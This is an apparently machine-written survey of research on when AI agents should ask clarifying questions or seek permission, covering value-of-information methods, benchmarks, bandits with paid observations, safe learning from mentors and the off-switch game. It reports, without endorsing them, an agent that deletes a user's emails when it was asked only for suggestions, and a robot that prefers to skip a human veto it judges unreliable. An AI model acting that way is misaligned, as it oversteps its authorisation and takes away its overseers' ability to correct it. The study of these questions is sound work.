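If the agent asks nothing, it should archive everything, which has an expected loss of 4. If it asks whether the user wants to keep a copy and the answer is "no", it can delete everything and lose nothing. If the answer is "yes", archiving is still best, with an expected loss of 2.5. The probability of a "yes" is 0.4, so asking lowers the expected loss to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The answer is therefore worth 3, and the net value of asking is 1 if c = 2. Asking whether to delete only duplicates is initially worth just 1, which is less than c, so the agent should not start with that question. After the user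 says "yes" to keeping a copy, the duplicates question is worth 2.5, and the agent should then ask it.

The calculation is simple, but every input is the model's own guess, and any meaning the model fails to list gets no weight. Earlier systems used similar guesses for a simpler purpose. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had a model generate possible solutions and choose the question with the highest information gain, without weighing the consequences of a mistake.

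In some settings, a program can calculate the possible replies to a question instead of guessing them. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of Battleship in which one player either fires at a hidden ship or asks a partner a yes-or-no question. Their agent translates each question into Python code and runs it on many boards that fit the evidence so far. It picks the question with the highest information gain, but asks it only if the discounted chance of hitting a ship afterwards is higher than the chance of hitting one now. The discount acts as a query cost. The agent also allows for wrong answers, since the human partners in the study were right only 92.5% of the time. These methods raised the small model Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people from 8% to 82%. Before they were added, 18.5% of its questions could not have given it any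 new information.

### Testing the procedure at different stakes

Dong and colleagues tested the full procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. Two were the guessing games, in which the agent earned 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 points for diagnosing one of 15 diseases. In the third, the agent saw a user's five previous flight choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online for a user whose request left out details such as size and colour.

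Two of the games show how the stakes affect the number of questions when each question deducts 0.05 points. In the diagnosis game, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence asked nine questions and named the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, asked thirteen in total, and named the right one. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it estimated that another was worth only 0.05 points. It had the right animal but was only 55% confident. Because that was below the 90% threshold, the other agent continued to the seventeenth question.

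Dong and colleagues compared the method with asking fixed numbers of questions, letting the model judge when to ask, and using confidence thresholds tuned for each task and query cost. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest reported margin was 1.36 points, for Gemini on the two guessing games. The scores appear to combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20.

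| Query cost | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The abstract describes the 1.36 as a gain in high-cost settings, but the method lost at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than an agent that never asked. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well as that agent on average, so the method probably overestimated the value of its questions. The appendix also gives different scores for Gemini at a cost of 0.05, with a lead of only 0.26.

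The results text gives a larger gap for GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, with 14.14 for the value-of-information agent against 11.49, but this compares the agent only with confidence thresholds. A fixed plan of 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the disease scored 14.40, slightly more than the agent, so the count of 18 must include small deficits as matches.

The stronger evidence for the method is that it needed fewer questions. With it, GPT-4.1 came close to the fixed plan's score using about 12 questions instead of 20 in the animal game and eight instead of ten in the diagnosis task. In the flight task, it earned as much with an average of 1.5 questions as it did with a fixed four. Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but a designer still has to supply the query cost and the points for each outcome. The method also relies on the model's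 probabilities, which were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

### Acting first and being corrected

Dong and colleagues' agent gets only one chance to act. In many conversations, however, a user who gets the wrong result can simply correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes REVOIR, a procedure that takes this into account. It estimates the value of acting as

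V(act) = R₀ + P × (R₁ − k)

where R₀ is the expected reward from the first attempt, P the probability of a correction, R₁ the expected reward from trying again, and k the user's cost of writing the correction. REVOIR takes P to be 1 minus the weight of the likeliest meaning. It then compares this value with the value of asking first.

Suppose the folder agent can move a folder with q = 0.1 to a recycle bin, and having to restore it is a loss of 6 for the owner. If the owner always notices a mistake in time, acting first has an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 2 for asking. If the owner may notice too late and lose 100, acting first is better only when the chance of noticing in time is above about 85%.

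The table shows results from tests of REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. These results are for the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a simulated user. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to alternate between reasoning and acting. Answer quality is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions if the first answer is final | Questions plus corrections if the user can correct it | Answer quality with corrections |
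|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 1.73 + 1.34 = 3.07 | 0.562 |
| Same, but maximizing information gain | 5.32 | 5.66 + 1.25 = 6.91 | 0.577 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 9.91 + 1.95 = 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 + 0.64 = 5.09 | 0.568 |

Only REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible. It saved the user some effort, but its answers were no better than those of the ordinary ReAct agent. It also needed more computation. When the first answer was final, it processed about 17,000 tokens (units of text) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

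More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. When the designers raised the reasoning effort of a ReAct agent based on GPT-5.4-mini above "low", the agent asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, extra reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B only when the prompt also stated the costs, so the ordinary agents may have had no reason to consider asking.

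An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between asking a question and guessing what the user meant by answering several readings of a request at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this when allowed more than minimal reasoning, for example by listing the Santas from four versions of a film. Without asking anything, it scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. An agent asked to delete files cannot satisfy every reading of the request in this way.

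### How the agent represents what it believes

In a second test, REVOIR planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". All methods used Llama 3.1 70B. The fine-tuned agent had trained on the preferences of "familiar" users, and the examples in REVOIR's prompt also came from these users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
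|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |

The best version satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned agent. The result for new users is fairer, because the examples for familiar users included those users' own preferences.

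The gain came partly from how REVOIR represents preferences, not from value-of-information reasoning alone. When REVOIR weighed a few complete sets of preferences and had no examples, it did no better than ReAct. Giving each preference its own probability raised the result by about 16 points, with the same rule for deciding when to ask. Query costs had almost no effect, because each question subtracted only 0.0005 from a score between 0 and 1. REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing.

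REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so the test does not show whether it can choose the right moment to interrupt. According to Gulati and colleagues, decision-theoretic methods for language-model agents generally imply that timing matters, but earlier work had not measured how much it matters.

### Whether the agent can use the answer

The value-of-information formula assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the reply, but a real agent may ignore or misunderstand it. In the original folder example, a correct answer is worth 4.5 to an agent that always follows it, but only 2.25 to an agent that follows it half the time and otherwise leaves the folder in place. The lower value is barely more than the query cost of 2.

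In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a question's value to a particular agent. From the same point in a conversation, they run the agent several times with the question and several times without it, then take the difference between the average results. In the runs without the question, the agent can still ask questions itself, so one it was about to ask anyway has little measured value. The researchers use these differences to train a small program to predict which questions will help. They train the agent at the same time and keep updating the predictions, since a question's value changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them.

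With the small model Qwen3-4B, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. A version of Dong and colleagues' procedure, one of the alternatives tested, scored 49.2% on travel planning, compared with 26.7% for an agent with no special method. On another task from the same benchmark, it scored 39.0%, compared with 49.1% for that agent. Estimating values at the time of the decision requires no training, but it can lower an agent's score.

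### Finding the facts that change a plan

Tang and colleagues' Ask2Decide planning tasks test whether agents find facts that would change their decisions without any such procedure. In the shared-ride task, for example, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem, shows that only the first deadline affects the best plan. The operator knows both deadlines but answers only questions about specific things, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns neither.

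| Model | Questions per task | Decision-changing facts learned | Matching irrelevant facts learned | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. Missing information therefore caused most of the failures, although some models also struggled to solve the largest problems. The ranges given earlier for facts learned exclude GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions.

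Asking more did not help on large problems. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the facts that would change the decision and 39% of the irrelevant ones. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions. An agent could change one record at a time, solve the problem again, and ask about the changes that would ruin its plan, but it would still have to guess which changes were plausible.

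Coding agents also have trouble deciding when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the agent discovers missing or contradictory instructions only as it explores the task. When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, each recovered only a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved its results, including on a kind of task it had not been trained on.

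### What simulated users hide

Researchers often test these agents on simulated users, because testing on people is slow and expensive. Tang and colleagues checked how much difference this makes. They had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner, then compared these people with two simulated operators. The default was a language model with the facts and the answering rules in its prompt. They built the other, CalOp, from the recorded sessions.

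| | People | Default operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average loss of the final plan (0 to 1) | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Mistakes were easier to repair with the default operator than with people. With people, 32.9% of first plans and 7.6% of final plans were unworkable, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the default operator. Tests with the default operator therefore understated how well the agent did with people before any feedback and slightly overstated how well it did in the end.

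This matters most for an agent that acts first and relies on corrections. If it expects users to behave like the default operator, it will assume that they almost always respond to a mistake by supplying the missing fact. But a person may say only that the plan is wrong, and the agent must then guess again or ask after all. In a test of a related problem, the simulated user gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still gave the best answers when its first attempt was final.

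CalOp copies how often people reject a plan outright, give a hint or supply the fact. One call to a language model then selects the facts to mention, and another writes the reply. Over 11 measures of reply style and content, CalOp's average distance from people was about half the default operator's. It is less clear whether CalOp makes agents' results more realistic. The validation covered only final plans, where the differences were within the margin of error, but Ask2Decide's main score is for first plans. The participants also had the facts written down and could see whether each plan would work, whereas a busy dispatcher might forget a fact or get it wrong.

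Larger studies of customer-service agents also found that simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start, which made agents seem more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that using a different model to play the user could change an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

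Simulated users can also reject answers that real people would accept. In an evaluation of REVOIR, nine people judged whether answers would have satisfied them. When the simulated user accepted an answer, people agreed in 64 of 71 cases, but when it rejected one, they agreed in only 8 of 18. People accepted some of the rejected answers even though those answers missed the intended meaning. Real users may therefore send fewer corrections than the simulation predicts and miss some mistakes.

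## Asking while still learning the task

The calculations so far include only an answer's value for the current decision. An agent that meets similar cases again can reuse the answer, so asking may be worthwhile even if no single case would justify it.

Suppose the shared drive contains many folders of test results, and the agent doesn't know whether the team keeps them. Not knowing adds an expected loss of 0.5 per folder, and asking about the team's practice adds a loss of 2. The answer is worth 0.5N for N folders, so the agent should ask if there are more than four. An agent that considered each folder separately would never ask, and over ten folders its expected loss would be 5 instead of 2.

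Waiting reduces the number of folders that benefit. With ten folders in total:

| When the agent asks | Folders that benefit | Value of the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Before the fifth | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Before the seventh | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The agent may not know how many folders are coming. If each folder is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number is 1/(1 − δ), and asking is worthwhile when δ is above 0.75.

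### Bandits with paid observations

One answer is enough here, but often each answer is only a noisy sample. For example, users might prefer one way of sorting files on average, while individual reactions vary. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The learner's regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the best option, minus the expected total reward from its own choices.

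In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees the reward after every choice. With paid observations, it sees a reward only if it pays a query cost c, and its regret includes these payments. *Bandits with costly reward observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of content moderation, where reliable labels are expensive.

Regret grows faster with the number of cases, T, when each observation reduces the learner's reward. If two options differ by Δ in average reward, the learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better, because random variation makes small differences hard to detect.

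- If observations are free, each trial of the worse option loses Δ, so learning loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ.
- If each observation costs c, learning loses about c/Δ².
- If the learner never finds out, it can lose up to ΔT.

The hardest problems are those where learning and not learning lead to about the same regret. With free observations, these problems have Δ = 1/√T and regret of about √T. With paid observations, they have Δ = (c/T)^(1/3) and regret of about c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Seldin and colleagues introduced the paid-observation problem in 2014 and proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible worst-case rate, according to *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025).

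The table applies these formulas with c = 1 and ignores constant factors.

| Cases | Questions | Share of cases with a question | Regret per case | Regret per case if observations are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

The learner asks more questions in a longer task, but about a smaller share of the cases. It needs to ask far fewer if one option is better by a clear margin and the rewards are stable. Baudry and colleagues designed an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of T under those conditions, and at about the T^(2/3) rate if the rewards change arbitrarily. The algorithm requires exact knowledge of how often each kind of case occurs.

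### When to stop asking

If the rewards are stable and the learner knows how many cases remain, it should ask its questions first and then stop. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that skips a question has the same information in the next round but one fewer case in which to use an answer, so a question that wasn't worth asking before can't be worth asking now. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that a learner loses nothing by following such a two-phase plan, even when some options cost more to observe than others.

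An agent needs a longer initial learning phase when the task is longer. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that has to learn both what its actions do and what a person prefers, and that loses 1 unit of reward each time it asks the person a question. The paper proves that if the learning phase has a fixed length, the agent's regret is proportional to the length of the task, T, because there is always some chance that the agent settled on the wrong option and will keep choosing it. Asking at a fixed rate also fails, because an agent that asks about one case in a hundred loses an average of at least 0.01 per case, however much it already knows.

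Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, fails in the opposite way. It chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking the person is never the best action, since it always loses 1, so the method never asks. Jeon and Van Roy recommend information-directed sampling, which minimizes the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. They prove that its regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). In a test with 16 options, its regret grew at roughly the square root of T. This is consistent with the T^(2/3) rate, because that rate describes the hardest problem for each T, while the test averaged ten problems drawn at random.

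### Active reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions earn the most reward in each state, and its actions affect which states come next. Krueger and colleagues studied active reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees a reward only if it accepts a deduction of c from its total reward. Unlike the planners described earlier, which were given the rewards in advance, this agent has to learn them.

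Calculating the exact long-term value of a question is impractical even for a bandit. An agent that looks only one question ahead stops asking too soon, as with the weak link searches, because a single observation seldom changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues' alternative, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent asks if the total cost of those observations is less than the regret it expects from committing now times an adjustable factor. If six observations might change its mind, each costs c = 2 and the factor is 1, the agent asks as long as the expected regret is above 12.

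In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it did reasonably well at query costs of both c = 2 and c = 50. Some alternatives ignored the cost and did badly at one level or the other.

When actions lead to new states, some rewards are not worth knowing. For example, the opening position in chess occurs once in every game, so learning its reward can't improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea on a path where most states were unavoidable. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did better there, because they didn't ask about the unavoidable ones. On a simpler chain of states, the same methods asked so many questions that they did worse overall than methods that simulated several query limits and picked the best. When the penalty for asking was high, never asking also did remarkably well on the chain. The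 researchers describe these experiments as limited.

Their model assumes that answers arrive immediately and that the agent can always get one by accepting a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers tasks in which the agent can see some rewards only sometimes, or never, and has to work out where it is likely to see them.

### Learning with a fixed number of questions

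A help budget can replace the query cost here too. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) prove that with A options, T rounds and a budget of B questions, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to T√(A/B). Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore doubles this minimum.

The simplest plan is to ask whenever the budget allows. Efroni and colleagues show that this works well if cases arrive at random and the budget doesn't depend on what the agent does. But suppose the agent is allowed one more question on random days, and finance folders arrive on those days while engineering folders arrive on the others. The agent uses every question on finance and learns nothing about engineering. In the paper's version of this example, the regret over T rounds is at least T/4, even though the agent can ask in half of them.

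Their remedy is to ask only when the agent is uncertain enough. For each option, the agent keeps a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true average reward. It asks when this interval is wider than about 1/√B, where B is the available budget. With a budget of 100, the cutoff is about 0.1, and with 10,000 it is about 0.01. Once the agent knows enough about finance folders, it saves its questions for engineering folders. Efroni and colleagues prove that this rule comes close to the best possible regret even if an adversary chooses the cases and the budget.

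Another signal of when to ask is how much an agent's total reward might vary from its current position. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to estimate this variance, without any expert calls, and then had it call an expert where the variance was high. They compared it with rivals trained with a penalty for each call. Training each rival took about 70,000 expert calls in simpler mazes. In a maze where many places looked alike, the robot did better than a rival when both could make between about two and eight calls. But in a maze with a risky shortcut, the rival did better because it had learned to take the shortcut and call for help there, while Singi and colleagues' robot went around it.

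A more complex rule for when to ask may add little on an easy task. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), a simulated robot arm asked for help only when its learning stalled or got worse.

| When the arm asked | Success rate | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When learning stalled | 100% | 0.66 |
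| Always | 100% | 1.33 |

The rule halved the number of questions compared with always asking, but so did asking at random. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help was about equally useful at any time.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All of these methods let the agent make mistakes and improve later. That is acceptable if each mistake does limited harm, but an agent that destroys the only copy of a file can't make up for it by sorting the remaining files well. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and studies how an agent can learn without causing one.

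At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, a person with a fixed way of choosing actions. If the agent queries, it takes the mentor's action and learns by remembering it. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

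The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of getting through the whole task safely. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task minus the agent's. This total regret must approach zero, whereas in a bandit problem it is enough for the average regret per case to do so.

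An agent with a mentor still needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x and takes the mentor's action for x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the payoff changes by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Here L is a constant that limits how quickly the risk can change, and it does not represent the stakes.

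### Why limited questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues' first theorem is that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor falls to zero as the task gets longer, the agent's regret approaches 1 in some problems. In those problems, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. There are more sections than the agent has queries, so in most of them the agent has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

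Local generalization limits the harm from each wrong guess because the risk must rise gradually from zero at one edge of a section and fall back to zero at the other, so narrower sections mean smaller risks. But if the number of sections grows more slowly than the number of steps, these risks still add up to near-certain catastrophe. With 100 million steps, a million sections, 100,000 queries and a constant of L = 1, the agent has no answer for at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrongly at about 45 million steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 4 million, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

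### When the agent can become self-sufficient

The negative result depends on a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues' second theorem covers mentors whose policy, or rule for choosing actions, belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes, even against an adversary. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. Under either condition, the total regret and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as the task gets longer.

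The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following.
2. At randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. These random queries can also reveal mistakes the agent didn't suspect.
3. At other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the action that policy recommends.
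4. If the mentor chose that action in a similar enough situation before, the agent takes it. Otherwise it queries the mentor.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the harm each mistake can do. The product of these two limits bounds the total regret. A stricter check makes mistakes less harmful but requires more queries, because the agent needs examples closer to every situation it might meet. The proof shows that, as tasks get longer, the agent can tighten the check slowly enough to keep queries rare while driving the total regret to zero.

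### Actions that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it faces the same sequence of situations as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which states they reach, sometimes permanently. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent needs help because it can't know beforehand which is which.

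Regret in this model compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that chooses Hell therefore can't count as successful just for doing as well as possible there.

The proof has three steps. The first turns an ordinary learning algorithm that sees every correct answer into one that learns from random queries. The second adds the similarity check, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The algorithm can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor or by acting worse in the states it reaches. The total loss from both is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. That regret approaches zero, so the average reward lost per step does too.

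The share of steps on which the agent makes a query can fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, this share falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share of queries in a million steps | Share of queries in a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

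The upper bound on lost reward per step shrinks at the same slow rate. Real situations usually take many numbers to describe, so the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but not that it could do so in a reasonable time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

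### Can an agent rely on the mentor and on similarity?

Both theorems compare the agent with the mentor, so how safe they show the agent to be depends on how safe the mentor is. An agent that matches a mentor who is 99.9% safe at each step will still probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. The theorems also assume that the mentor is available at every step and follows the same policy throughout. A person who becomes less careful after many requests would break the second assumption, probably early in the task, when most situations are unfamiliar to the agent.

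An agent can sometimes outperform its mentor. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The proof requires the number of states and the number of hypotheses about the world to be finite.

Similarity is harder to guarantee. Two folders may have almost the same name, size and date, even though one holds the only signed copy of a contract. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They reply that a good description would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones. The researchers compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs,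 which nobody has built.

The theorems require some assumption of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's action were catastrophic, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible to guarantee even for some learnable policies.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent can follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. The policy works well in familiar situations but may cause unlimited harm in unfamiliar ones. The agent tries the policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and abstains wherever the results show harm. If situations keep coming from a fixed source, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

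The agent must be cautious in this model, because one that acts in the first round no matter how unfamiliar the situation is can have infinite expected regret. But the agent learns nothing when it abstains. If every situation is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

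## Asking for permission and asking for facts

In the models so far, an agent asks because a person may know something it doesn't, as in "Which file do you mean?" "May I delete this file?" can be different, because an agent may know everything relevant about the file and still lack authorization, which is permission from someone entitled to give it.

Any colleague who knows the shared drive can tell the agent that nobody needs a folder, but only the folder's owner or whoever is in charge of the drive can permit the agent to delete it. The colleague's statement may be false. Permission is a decision rather than a statement of fact, so it changes what the agent may do even if the person who gave it decided badly.

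A single reply often both answers a request for permission and provides facts. An owner who refuses permission usually has a reason, so the refusal is also evidence that the folder matters. Perhaps permission is just a kind of information, and the value-of-information models already cover it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models asking for permission. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's sole aim is to maximize the human's utility. It can act at once, announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or veto it, or switch itself off.

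| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if the human would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the human vetoes the action exactly when it would do harm, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Giving the human the chance to veto therefore adds 5.

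In general, let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action with utility U. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action only when U is at least zero. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They note that the same argument proves that free information cannot lower expected utility. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is at least zero, and waiting lets it benefit from knowing.

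The gain disappears if the human's choice has nothing to do with U. If the human allowed 90% of actions at random, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 from acting at once.

### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 50 = 9 − 14e

This is more than 4 only when e is below 5/14, or about 0.36. Above that, a robot that maximizes only the human's utility should go ahead without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

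In the folder example, the same calculation gives the owner's permission to delete a value of 4.5 − 14.5e. The owner's answer about whether anyone needs the folder has the same value, so in this model it makes no difference whether the agent asks for permission or for the fact.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human would veto 27% of the good actions in the example but allow only 0.7% of the harmful ones. Waiting would then be worth about 6.5.

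Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that a player who makes mistakes doesn't belong in game theory, which assumes rational players. They replace the fallible human with a rational player who has the human's true utility function with some probability, and its exact opposite otherwise. The behaviour is the same, but the analysis no longer needs bell-shaped beliefs or a particular formula for mistakes. It depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each of those two cases.

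Let v be the probability that the human vetoes a good action and w the probability that the human allows a harmful one. In the example, waiting is worth 9(1 − v) − 5w. (The printed theorem has the wrong reliability term for harmful actions, but the proof has the right one.)

| Human | v | w | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Too lenient | 0 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Too cautious | 30% | 0 | 6.3 |
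| Allows everything | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Vetoes everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The robot should act without waiting if the gains lost to wrong vetoes, 9v, exceed the losses that correct vetoes prevent, 5(1 − w). Waiting has no advantage over acting at once if the person allows everything.

Wängberg and colleagues also treat the game as one where the players can conflict. A robot that considers the human too unreliable will prefer not to leave the decision to them, even though its only purpose is to benefit that human.

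### An agent that is certain of a yes

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions and that she has lost nothing important.

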